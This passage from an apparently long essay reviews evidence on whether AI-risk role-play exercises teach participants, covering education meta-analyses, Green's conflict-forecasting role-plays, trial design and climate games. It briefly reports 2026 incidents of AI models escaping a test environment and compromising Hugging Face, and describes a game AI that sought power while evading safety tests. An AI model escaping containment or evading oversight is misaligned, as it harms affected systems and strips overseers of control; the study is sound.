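These students are similar to the engineers whom AI exercises are meant for, but their classes weren't much like the exercises. Freeman and colleagues counted a course as active whether students spent as little as a tenth of the time answering quiz questions or had no lectures at all. They compared these courses with ones where the teacher talked continuously. Critics have objected to such a broad definition. *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures*, a meta-analysis of one specific method, guided inquiry, found a smaller effect on test scores, 0.29. The teachers in the studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed had also volunteered to try something new.

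A workshop where engineers work in pairs on the flaws in a safety test is also active learning. The research on university courses supports that workshop at least as well as it supports a four-hour role-play in which participants act as the Chinese government.

### What the other group was doing

Research on educational games is closer to the subject, though most of it covers computer games. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Sitzmann, 2011) combined 65 comparisons with 6,476 trainees. Those who played had 11% more factual knowledge and 14% more knowledge of how to do things than the comparison groups. They also remembered 9% more later, and their confidence in their own ability was 20% higher.

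In some studies, the comparison group did a lab experiment or an assignment in place of the game, according to Sitzmann's (2010) summary for company trainers. In others, it had the same basic teaching as the players and nothing extra, so the players' advantage in those studies could come from additional teaching of any kind. Comparison groups that had an engaging activity learned more than the players did. Sitzmann also found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published, so the average gains are probably too high.

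Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games*, covered 39 studies with 5,547 learners. ("Serious" games are games made for teaching or training.) The overall effect on learning was 0.29, but it varied a great deal with how researchers had set up the comparison:

| Kind of comparison | Number | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
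| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learners assigned at random | 35 | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| Learners not assigned at random | 42 | 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| One session | 47 | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.26 |
| Several sessions | 30 | 0.54 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
| Against lectures or reading | 25 | 0.06 | −0.20 to 0.33 |
| Against exercises or other active teaching | 24 | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

Active learning kept its advantage in studies that used random assignment, but the advantage of games almost disappeared. This may be because keen teachers choose to use games, and their students would have done well anyway. The figure for single sessions is just as much of a problem for people who run AI exercises, because most of their players come only once. The single sessions in these studies lasted between 18 minutes and three hours. A four-hour exercise might do better, but these studies don't show that it would.

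The last two rows seem to contradict Sitzmann, who found that games did worse against active teaching. Wouters and colleagues point out that nearly all their comparisons with lectures or reading involved a single session, which could explain the low figure. Among single-session comparisons, the effect against active teaching was also small, at 0.18. The two analyses leave open whether games have a larger advantage over lectures or over good exercises. Neither gives much support to the claim that one session of a game teaches more than a lecture.

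Some of the other results are more encouraging for role-play. The effect relative to conventional teaching was 0.66 for people who played in groups, mostly pairs, and 0.22 for those who played alone. In nine single-session comparisons that tested people twice, the effect was 0.14 straight after the session and 0.40 later. Wouters and colleagues suggest that players may process the material more deeply and so remember it better once readers' memory of the text has faded. They also warn that some players may have kept playing between the two tests. People are unlikely to repeat an exercise that needs a dozen people and a facilitator, although they do keep discussing a good game.

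Only two of the 77 comparisons were with adults over 25, so all of this is indirect evidence about a 40-year-old founder.

In both analyses, games worked better alongside other teaching than on their own. In Wouters and colleagues' data, the effect was 0.41 for games combined with other methods and 0.20 for games alone. Sitzmann argues that games are good for practising with knowledge, but that people need to acquire it first. An engineer who doesn't yet know what a misaligned model is should probably hear or read an explanation before role-playing a negotiation over one. Sitzmann also found that a game's entertainment value made no difference to learning, though designers tend to assume it helps.

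Newer research is somewhat more favourable to games. *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes* combines 40 randomised trials in public health education, with 8,764 participants, and reports gains in knowledge over traditional or non-interactive teaching. Because every trial was randomised, this result counts against the near-zero figure that Wouters and colleagues found for randomised studies. But the gains were again larger when people played several times. They were also larger among adolescents, and the games were mostly compared with fairly passive teaching.

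### Role-play with adults

Most trials of role-play with adults are small and come from medicine and nursing. *The Effectiveness of Peer Education, Mentorship and Role-Playing Approaches* covers two Iranian studies, one with 50 nursing students and one with 70. In the 2018 study, by Delnavaz and colleagues, students played patients and nurses while a control group had a lecture with slides. Both groups improved, and the review reports that the role-players scored significantly higher. But *Is the use of standardized patients more effective than role-playing*, a meta-analysis, cites the same study as finding no significant improvement in students' skills or theoretical knowledge. Because the two reviews disagree about what the trial found, they are a poor basis for setting a training budget.

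Role-play has no obvious advantage over other active teaching methods. *Effect of two teaching methods on nursing students' acquisition of patient-centered communication* describes a trial in which some students practised on each other and others practised with people trained to act as patients. Both groups got better at communicating with older patients, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. *Moderate benefit of escape room game on learning outcome in medicine* reports that medical students who played the game scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test than students in related classes. The confidence interval ran from −0.1 to 0.53, so the game may have had no benefit.

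Practice seems to improve people's performance more than their knowledge. *Simulated virtual on-call training programme for improving non-specialised junior doctors' confidence* cites a meta-analysis of 17 studies in critical care, in which simulation improved performance but not scores on knowledge tests. It also cites an experiment by Semler and colleagues, who taught medical interns by lecture, demonstration or simulation. Demonstration and simulation each improved teamwork more than lectures did.

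If the same holds for AI, an exercise is a sensible way to practise running an emergency call or negotiating an inspection clause, but a rather expensive way to learn how export controls work. If watching a demonstration teaches teamwork about as well as taking part, organisers could also let 50 engineers watch 12 people play, at very little extra cost. No one seems to have tested this with an AI exercise.

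Disaster training is the closest match to the AI emergencies, and a mixture of lectures and exercises looks best there. In *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, a review of training for nurses and others, lectures alone improved preparedness, but lectures combined with tabletop exercises improved it more. This fits the findings of Sitzmann and of Wouters and colleagues. However, people who get both a lecture and an exercise also tend to get more hours of training, which may explain some of the difference.

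### Feeling that you have learned

Organisers of AI exercises usually have only the players' opinions of how much they learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested how reliable such opinions are.

A study at Harvard compared two ways of teaching 149 students in two introductory physics courses. For one class, a randomly chosen half of each course heard a polished lecture, while the other half tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the answers. For the next class, on a different topic, the halves swapped methods. Handouts, slides and worked solutions were identical, so the only difference was whether students attempted the problems themselves. After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test.

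Harvard students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test, but their feeling of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower. Choosing between the methods by questionnaire would therefore have meant picking the less effective one.

Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the effort of the active classes for a failure to learn. A fluent lecture is easy to follow, and people take that ease as a sign that they have understood. Working on a problem you can't yet solve is frustrating. Of 17 students the researchers interviewed afterwards, 15 found the active classes disjointed. In the survey, students who thought the instructor was effective also felt they had learned more. Once the researchers took this into account, the teaching method made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned.

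Players could easily make the opposite mistake and overrate role-play, because it is more fun than a physics problem and has no answer sheet to show them what they got wrong. The physics students could see themselves failing to reach the right answer.

*Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* describes a small study of 18 emergency doctors in training. Their average confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, and everyone who answered the second survey agreed that the exercise was an effective way to teach. Scores on the medical questions only rose from 63% to 64%. The exercise may therefore have raised confidence without adding much knowledge, and organisers who used only a satisfaction form would have recorded it as a complete success. However, only 13 people answered afterwards and there was no control group, so the study could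 have missed a real gain in knowledge.

The ratings above 8 out of 10 for the AI Futures Project's exercise are evidence of the same kind, as is a report from one player who tried both that exercise and a 90-minute game. The player said the AI Futures session took more than six hours and felt they had "maybe learned approximately as much" from the short game. If that is right, organisers could use the short game to reach four times as many people in the same number of hours. But the player might also have said this if they had learned very little from either, or had learned different things from each and couldn't compare them.

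Experts' reports of their own learning deserve a little more trust. In the Harvard courses, students who knew more physics beforehand judged more accurately how much they had learned. An experienced safety researcher who reports learning something from a game is therefore more reliable than a founder who is new to the subject, though founders are the people the organisers most want to teach.

### Two games about bias in AI

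Hardly anyone has measured what people learn from a game about AI. Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues measured this with 16 girls aged 13 to 18 at a five-day summer workshop (*Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI*, 2026).

In the first game, Diversity Duel, two pairs each get an occupation, such as teachers or construction workers. Each pair has 45 seconds to write a prompt of at most six words that makes an image generator produce as diverse a group of people as possible. All four players then vote on the better picture. The limit falls to five words and then four. In the second game, Secret Agent, four players take turns adding two words to a shared prompt. One of them is secretly trying to make the picture less diverse, and the others have to work out who it is.

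Before playing Diversity Duel, the girls saw a set of AI-generated pictures of doctors and nurses that showed a clear gender bias. Ten thought they were good images and one thought they weren't. After the game, they saw similar pictures of executives and their assistants, and five thought the images were good while seven didn't. Before Secret Agent, seven disagreed with the statement "Bias in AI is not harmful", and afterwards 13 did.

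These are large changes for such short games, but there was no control group, and the workshop also taught the girls about stereotypes and algorithmic bias directly. The girls also saw different pictures before and after Diversity Duel, so some may just have found the bias easier to see in the second set. Everyone answered the questions around the time of the game, so we don't know what they remembered a month later.

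The question for Secret Agent was also a poor match for the game's lesson. Solyst and colleagues wanted players to understand that an AI system needs some biases to work, and that only some biases do harm. A girl who thought all bias was bad would have disagreed with the statement just as firmly as one who had understood the lesson. The discussions are better evidence. One player thought a bias about which gender does which job was very harmful, but a bias about which shoes suit an outfit didn't matter.

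The researchers' observations of Secret Agent may be useful to people who design games with a misaligned AI. The saboteur had to choose her words carefully to bring out the model's bias without giving herself away, much as someone playing a misaligned AI has to think carefully about safeguards. But some of the detective work was about who looked guilty and had little to do with the prompts. Adults hunting for a hidden traitor could get distracted in the same way, and learn more about how well their colleagues bluff than about AI.

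There is even less evidence on the larger exercises. In early 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described an evaluation led by Lara Mani of Intelligence Rising's players as forthcoming. It could show which lessons players say they learned, but finding out whether a lecture would have taught the same lessons requires giving the lecture to a similar group and testing both groups.

### A trial that would settle it

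Such a trial is quite easy to design, but it would need a lot of players. Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, about the average in Wouters and colleagues' analysis, at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives the number of people in each arm of the trial:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula assumes that each person's result is independent of everyone else's, but results within the same game are not independent, because a brilliant facilitator or a war in the second round affects all 12 players.

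If a tenth of the variation in test scores comes from which game people were in, the within-game correlation is 0.1. That figure is a guess, since nobody has measured it for an AI exercise. It would multiply the required number of people by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.1, so the game arm would need about 368 people, or 31 games of 12. A correlation of 0.2 would require 47 games.

Deslauriers and colleagues could analyse their students as individuals because each student had both kinds of teaching with the same classmates, and videos showed no obvious sign of students influencing each other's reactions. Role-play depends on players influencing each other, so analysing players individually without accounting for this would make a trial's results look more certain than they were.

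The trial needs at least two other arms:

- A lecture arm, in groups of 12, with the same facilitators as lecturers. They would explain the same facts, roles and assumptions as the game, go through what happened in an earlier session, and take questions for as long as the game lasts.
- A reading arm, also in groups of 12, with a written scenario based on that same earlier session. People would read it, take notes and discuss it for the same length of time.

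With 31 groups in each arm, the trial needs 1,116 people. At four hours each, that is nearly 4,500 hours, excluding the test. At the pace of Intelligence Rising's three facilitators, the game arm alone would take nearly three years. Comparing the game with two alternatives also makes a false positive more likely than a single comparison would. Halving the significance threshold to correct for this raises the number to 37 groups per arm. Testing people beforehand as well would reduce that number, by about a quarter if their first and last scores had a correlation of 0.5.

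Organisers should assign people at random only after they have agreed to join whichever of the three arms they are given. Otherwise, the people who like games would end up playing, and some of those assigned the reading would not turn up. Offering everybody a game after the last test might keep them in the study.

The choice of test matters as much as the numbers. In the Harvard study, the person who wrote the tests saw only a list of learning objectives and none of the course materials, and the instructors never saw the tests. A trial of an AI-risk game could do the same. Some questions would cover facts, such as what an inspector would need to see in a data centre. To test skill, participants could look for ways to cheat on an unfamiliar draft agreement between two AI companies, and graders who don't know which arm each participant was in would mark the answers. The test should also include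 false statements that a game might make believable, for instance about how quickly a government can take over a company, because players might find more loopholes than people who attended the lecture but also hold more false beliefs.

Everyone would take one test on the day and another two or three months later. The delayed test is essential because the results changed so much between the first and second tests in the nine comparisons that tested people twice. But trials tend to lose participants before the delayed test. *Game versus Lecture-Based Learning in Disaster Risk Education* reports a 97% response rate after two months, but its 332 participants were Iranian school pupils, who are much easier to find again than founders.

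A trial of this size could still miss a small benefit. Detecting an effect of 0.1, which Wouters and colleagues found for single sessions, would take about 275 games per arm, too many to be practical. Detecting an effect of 0.47, as in the university courses, would take only 13 per arm. Thirty-one games would therefore be enough to show whether role-play is much better than a lecture, and it probably ought to be much better to be worth four hours and a trained facilitator.

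Incident drills would be the easiest place to start. A trial with groups of five and the same within-group correlation needs 49 groups per arm, or 245 people, and a round of HAIWIRE takes about 15 minutes. A large AI company could recruit 735 engineers for three arms, run the sessions during lunch breaks, and have its first results after a week.

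## Whether what happens in a game is evidence about the world

The best evidence that watching a simulated treaty collapse should change an engineer's view of real treaties at all comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher. He had groups of students act out real conflicts and compared their decisions with what the real parties had done. The groups matched the real decision about twice as often as people who had only read about the conflict.

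### How well role-players predicted real decisions

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six conflicts. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped one, in which only one side was present, and added three. Each student read about a single role and adopted it, then read a description of the conflict, usually with the names changed. The students met in groups, negotiated for up to about an hour, and chose their decision from a short list. Other students read the material alone and picked the decision they thought most likely, as did experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions.

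The table gives the share of forecasts that matched the real decision.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Students in role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker and supermarkets, over selling its goods | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
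| Two US phone companies, over a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers of a steel company, over an investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee and her employer, over a pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Few people would have predicted this result. When Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what they expected, their median guesses were 50% for the game theorists and 40% for the role-players.

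*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested whether people could predict decisions in conflicts as well by imagining themselves in each party's position as by role-playing. Students at a naval postgraduate school, who counted as experts, were right 31% of the time and second-year undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. On the same nine conflicts, groups who took the roles and dealt with each other were right 60% of the time. The advantage therefore seems to come from facing other people who want something different, which AI exercises also involve.

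Researchers who commented on the 2002 results suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. Green chose the three new cases with this in mind, and the game theorists' accuracy rose to 39%, still well below the role-players' 63%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, thought the design had favoured the game theorists, so the true advantage of role-play was probably larger. But Armstrong was hardly neutral, having collected much of the role-play data.

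The limits Green acknowledges are more serious. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and nobody can show that they are typical. For six of them, the list of possible decisions was written after the conflict ended, so knowing the outcome could have influenced the wording. In the other two, the football and nurses' disputes, role-players were right 60% and 82% of the time, so hindsight probably doesn't explain the result.

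Even under these conditions, a single group was wrong 38% of the time. Green got better forecasts by taking the most common decision among the 10 to 22 groups that played each conflict, which was correct in seven of the eight cases. A founder who plays an AI exercise once sees only one group's result.

### From a pay dispute to an AI race

The principal negotiators in the nurses' dispute had checked that its description was accurate, and the main unknown was how people would react. In an AI game, nobody knows what the technology will be able to do either, and players can't find that out by negotiating, so the facilitator has to decide it or leave it to dice.

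Green's groups also made only one decision, from three to six options. An AI race involves a long chain of decisions, most of them without a list of options. If a group had a 62% chance of matching reality at each step, and the steps were independent, its chance of matching five in a row would be 0.62⁵, or about 9%. In practice the steps aren't independent, because one wrong early decision can lead the players into a situation the real parties would never face.

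Green could also look up the right answer. Nobody can yet do that for a race to transformative AI, so Intelligence Rising has no accuracy figure comparable to Green's 62%.

The experiments do support smaller exercises about an imminent decision. A company that wants to know how a rival would respond to a proposed joint pause could ask ten groups to act out the meeting. Around 1999, when the New Zealand government was splitting up its electricity generator, executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, did something similar. They played the managers of the generating companies in a simulated market, but ignored the results because they were so far from what they expected. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play "had already foretold the future". Stories like this are weak evidence on their own, though, because people are much less likely to retell the ones in which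 the role-play was wrong.

### Why no team waited

In the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all of them. This finding relies on the facilitators' memories, which are more likely to be accurate about something that never happened than about something that happened "often".

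Nobody held back at the last step, though some teams had paused before reaching AGI. Ignorance is a poor explanation for this, because many players already knew and worried about AI risk.

There are at least three explanations: the players were responding to incentives that real companies would also face, they had no future to protect after the last turn, or they had nothing real to lose.

Competition can make a team rush to deploy its system, but the last turn of a game makes it rush however weak the competition is. Suppose a team cares only about winning, and its system has a 50% chance of being safe. On the last turn, a team that waits cannot win, so it should deploy even if the chance of safety is only 1%. Now suppose one more turn remains, in which safety research would raise the chance to 80%, but a rival has a 30% chance of deploying first and winning. Waiting gives the team a 0.7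 × 0.8, or 56%, chance of winning, compared with 50% if it deploys now, so it should wait. If the rival's chance is 40%, waiting gives only 48%, and the team should deploy now.

Several teams in the games often reached transformative AI at about the same time, but sometimes only one did, and those teams didn't wait either. This suggests that rivalry was not the only reason teams didn't wait, although a lone leader might still have feared an attack from the runner-up.

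The scoring also treats a catastrophe too lightly. A team loses whether a rival wins safely or an unsafe AI ruins the world, but a real chief executive with a family should see an enormous difference between those outcomes. The scoring can't be the only cause of the players' haste, though. The 2019 version had no formal victory conditions, yet Avin and colleagues noticed that players in almost all games kept putting everything they could spare into more advanced technology, even when earlier advances had proved risky.

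The case that Green dropped in 2005 also counts against the idea that people play unrealistically whenever they have nothing at stake. Groups played the board of a drug company in a conflict with consumers over one of its products, Panalba. The role-players had no money in the company, but in 76% of 83 role-plays they made the same decision as the real board. Green describes the real board as acting out of self-interest. Only 34% of the forecasts by outside judges were correct. However, Armstrong, who wrote the case, had made up some details to emphasize how extreme it was, and the board wasn't facing a global catastrophe.

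All three explanations are probably partly right. But knowing which turn is the last, together with the scoring, would be enough to produce this result even if real companies had every reason to wait. Nobody has tried to separate the causes. If teams didn't know which turn was the last and still never waited, the finding would be much stronger evidence about companies.

### Why a pause in training is a different decision

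In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work for safety reasons after its models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). After a two-week pause in training, it kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold, while work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also attributes the decision to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities.

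Anthropic had also stopped some training by early September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Axios reported in August that both companies were slowing the release of some models.

These pauses refute the broad claim that companies in a race never hold back, but not the narrower finding from the games, because pausing training gives up much less than refusing to deploy on the last turn. A company that pauses training can keep selling its existing models and start again in two weeks, and Axios wrote that neither company "is stopping". A team that refuses to deploy gives up the prize it has pursued all game. OpenAI was also responding to incidents that had already happened, whereas the teams had to act on a risk that might not materialise. Its rivals were under similar pressure, and all the leading companies had signed a letter about "pacing" AI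 development.

The game's turns are also too long to include such pauses. Each turn represents two years, so players have no reason to mention a two-week delay, which is about 2% of a turn. The nearest equivalent in the game is a pause before AGI, which some teams chose.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a closer comparison. Staff were already using a model built for long tasks when it began to fail in ways that the company's tests hadn't caught. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to write new tests. This was a decision about using a finished model, but only inside one company, and OpenAI could reverse it. No company has yet had to make the choice that ends the game, when the team must either deploy or wait. Companies can also release a model to a few selected partners first.

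### The same exercise with opposite endings

One player has described two sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise that began from different assumptions about which government was cautious. In one, the US government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it found both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The AI companies, Europe and the safety community behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

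The player thinks the difference came from bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks failed, the United States could expect to win the race, at some risk of losing control of the AI, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China was the one asking for a pause, it had little to offer and little to threaten with. It couldn't persuade partners like Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. It was also short of time, since the game started only about nine months before superintelligence.

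This is a good argument, but the two endings add little evidence for it. The person playing the AI drew its goals at random from a range that included aligned, misaligned and mixed ones, so a different draw might have saved the humans in the second game. Someone else involved thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more aggressively, and wanted to try again. Two sessions can't show that a pause works only if the United States leads it. A better way to check the argument is to look at how much computing power each country has and what China could offer in a negotiation.

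The sessions are better evidence about the exercise than about the world. If the organisers ran each version 20 times and the results held, humans would survive in half of all games, but that figure would reflect only how often the organisers had chosen each starting point.

### Who plays whom

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list several recurring patterns in games of Intelligence Rising, including that China tends to be more responsible and predictable than the United States. However, of the 43 games, 34 took place in Europe or the United States, eight were online and one was in Singapore. The people playing the Chinese government and the Chinese company also spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams. This may reflect how Chinese companies behave or only how people in Britain imagine them.

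The American roles have a similar problem. When an election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican one, agreements usually suffered and the game tended to end badly for the world. Players portrayed the new president in very different ways, which the facilitators interpret as further evidence that American political stability is critical to AI risk. A simpler explanation is that the players, who tended to be young, well-educated and affluent, didn't know what a Republican president would do. Foreign governments would share some of that uncertainty, so the facilitators may still be right that such uncertainty makes agreements fragile. But the bad endings depend on how these players imagined Republicans.

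Later events exposed an error in the choice of roles that more games with the same four teams would not have revealed. The standard game gave teams to large, established companies like Alphabet and Microsoft, and startups appeared only as shocks that the facilitator introduced. Microsoft was included mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The facilitators later acknowledged that small startups had been leading the most innovative work and producing the best-performing products. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that paused training in 2026, weren't teams in that version. A startup that needs its next model to attract investors is under different pressure from Alphabet, which has income from a huge advertising business.

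The AI in a game is also a portrayal. One reader of the account of the two sessions expected a real crisis to involve thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, reasoning that what a model tries to do depends largely on its users' instructions. Someone who had been involved replied that the game did include many such groups of AIs, but that the five largest controlled about 90% of the world's computing power. They disagree about how concentrated computing power will be, and playing the game can't settle that.

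Green's experiments give only mixed support for using more expert players to make games more accurate. In the nurses' dispute, two of the 22 groups consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, although both chose the real outcome when Green asked how the talks would have ended. The student groups usually reached an agreement in under an hour, and most of them matched the real outcome. In the steel company case, Green gave the leading roles in eight groups to students who considered themselves natural leaders or good at quantitative analysis. Five of those groups were right, compared with five of the other nine.

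Two groups of professionals are too few to show that expertise makes no difference. Green's players also all had the same facts and a short list of options, so their backgrounds had less chance to affect their choices. In Intelligence Rising, where players can propose almost anything, technical people and policy people play differently. Nobody seems to have given the same AI scenario to real executives and to students and compared what they did.

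### Possibilities and probabilities

A single game can show that something is possible, as long as the facilitator's rulings were plausible. In the session with the cautious Chinese government, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories even more important. Suppose all the computing power in the world equals 20 months of Taiwan's production, so that one month's output adds 5%. If an attack destroys three quarters of the existing stock, one month's output adds 20% to what remains. The player pointed out that the factories could gain importance in the same way without a war, if a much more efficient type of AI needed a new kind of chip. People who find the missile strikes far-fetched can still check that reasoning.

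Players can also find a gap in a plan. In the same session, the American companies' safety tests missed the AI's misalignment because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, and this AI sought power while respecting some ethical limits. An engineer who plays such a game can then check whether their own company's tests would catch an AI like that. If they wouldn't, the company has a real gap in its testing, even if the rest of the game's story was unlikely.

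Senior American officers found a flaw of this kind in the 1960s, when they used role-play to test a plan to bomb North Vietnam. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) recounts that limited bombing failed to achieve the military's aims in the exercise, and that not bombing at all had the best outcome. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. The exercise couldn't have shown how likely failure was, but it gave them a specific objection to answer before they went ahead.

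Estimating a probability requires a different kind of evidence. If the 43 games were independent and each included one clear chance to delay, we could be 95% confident that teams delay less than about 7% of the time. Another 400 games without a delay would lower that limit to below 1%. But this is the rate for games with these rules, players and facilitators, and we would learn nothing more about Alphabet or OpenAI from the extra 400. Using the figure as a forecast would require showing that a real company's decision resembles the last turn of the game, especially in what the company loses by waiting and what it can still do the following year.

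## Whether engineers and founders change their beliefs and conduct afterwards

An engineer may leave an exercise more worried about AI, better at judging how likely its dangers are, or ready to do something differently at work. One frightening afternoon is enough to raise concern. Better judgement means estimating the risks more accurately, which for some people would mean worrying less. Changing how one works takes authority, time and often money, and a worried engineer still has release deadlines to meet.

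More concern doesn't guarantee safer conduct either. A founder who has watched three rivals build AI recklessly might hire a safety team, or might start a fourth company to try to build it first and more responsibly.

Almost nobody has measured these outcomes separately for AI exercises. Researchers have come much closer with games about climate change.

### A climate negotiation with a tested model

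In World Climate, participants play six delegations at UN climate talks. The facilitator, playing the UN Secretary-General, asks them to keep warming well below 2 °C. They negotiate when their emissions will peak, how fast they will then fall, and who pays. The facilitator enters their pledges into a climate model, C-ROADS, which calculates the resulting warming in about a second. In the organisers' experience, the first round always misses the target, often with warming near 3.3 °C. The players ask why, then negotiate again.

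Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed participants before and after 39 sessions of 1.5 to 3 hours each. Of the 2,042 participants, 858 answered enough of both surveys to be included. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the effect sizes compare the same people before and after, not two separate groups.

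| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows that people are causing climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knows its impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understands how carbon dioxide builds up | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Feels urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Feels hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intends to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

Every measure rose between the two surveys, but there was no control group. The second survey came within days and measured only what people intended to do. Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge that answering the first survey may itself have influenced people.

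Participants who started in the top third for urgency became no more worried, while those in the bottom third became much more worried. Some of that rise is probably chance, because people with unusually low scores on one survey tend to score higher on the next. If AI exercises work the same way, they will do little to raise concern among the already worried people who often attend. But American participants who opposed government regulation of markets gained at least as much as those who favoured it, which is encouraging for organisers hoping to reach sceptical founders.

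Participants whose sense of urgency or hope grew also tended to report stronger intentions to act, but those who learned more facts did not. Rooney-Varga and colleagues conclude that emotion motivates people more than information does. Another possible explanation is that enthusiasm at the end of a session leads people to give higher ratings for both their feelings and their intentions, but doesn't help them answer factual questions.

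The gain in understanding is more convincing because the question has a right answer. People were emitting carbon dioxide about twice as fast as nature removed it, so holding emissions steady would let the level in the atmosphere keep rising. Players often discover this when their pledges fail. The share who understood it rose from a third to a half.

World Climate players can trust the correction because C-ROADS closely reproduces climate records since 1850 and the projections of larger models. A player who doubts the result can change an assumption, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and run the model again. AI games have no tested model that can calculate how much less likely a team's AI is to be misaligned if the team doubles its safety research, so the facilitator must decide or roll dice. An AI exercise could therefore raise players' sense of urgency just as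 much as World Climate does without making their beliefs any more accurate.

### Do the effects last, and do people act?

A later study of a related game, the Climate Action Simulation, followed people for longer. Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action*, report that gains in knowledge and engagement among 1,246 participants lasted six months, and that the game led to real-world action. According to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), participants attributed these actions to the game. That is better evidence than an intention to act, but some of them might have acted anyway. Climate Interactive promotes the game, and its executive director was one of the researchers.

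Landmann and colleagues (2024) did use a control group when they tested the same simulator online, without the role-play. People who used the simulator felt more able to evaluate policies with the help of such tools, and the comparison with the control group suggested that using it also changed their beliefs about what measures like carbon pricing achieve. Some of the benefit of the full game may therefore come from the simulator.

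A large randomised trial shows that support for a policy can rise without a matching change in behaviour. In *Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions*, Bradley, Chazottes and colleagues (2026) studied a compulsory three-hour workshop at ten French universities. Students alternate between making choices about their own lives and acting as the government in a group, and a simulation calculates the effect on their carbon footprints. The researchers randomly assigned each of 167 workshops to have its students surveyed either just before or just after the session.

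Among the 1,845 students, support for three costly policies was about 7 percentage points higher after the workshop. Support for a tax that would double the price of beef rose from 34% to about 41%. Students could also enter a €100 lottery and promise part of any winnings to a climate charity. Those who had taken the workshop promised €2.55 less on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Bradley and colleagues suggest that students may have thought they were unlikely to win, but that belief should also have made it easier to promise money.

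Only 18% of the students answered a second survey six weeks later, and they were more left-wing and ate less red meat than the rest. Among those who had first answered before the workshop, support for the beef tax was 22 points higher than it had been then. This effect was three times the original one, probably more because of who replied than because of the workshop. The comparison group had also taken the workshop by the second survey.

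A game can also stir players' emotions with almost no effect on their beliefs or conduct. Muradova and Beauvais (2025), in *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, randomly assigned 1,738 people in the UK and 1,290 in the US to one of two kinds of online story game. In one, players imagined themselves a century from now and made decisions during floods, fires and food shortages. In the other, they fought winged beasts on a fantasy island. The climate game raised British players' empathic concern by more than a full standard deviation and Americans' by 0.72, and left both groups feeling sadder and more helpless. But it had no overall effect on their beliefs about climate change or their support for climate policies. About 49% of British players were willing to sign a climate petition after the climate game, compared with 48% after the fantasy game.

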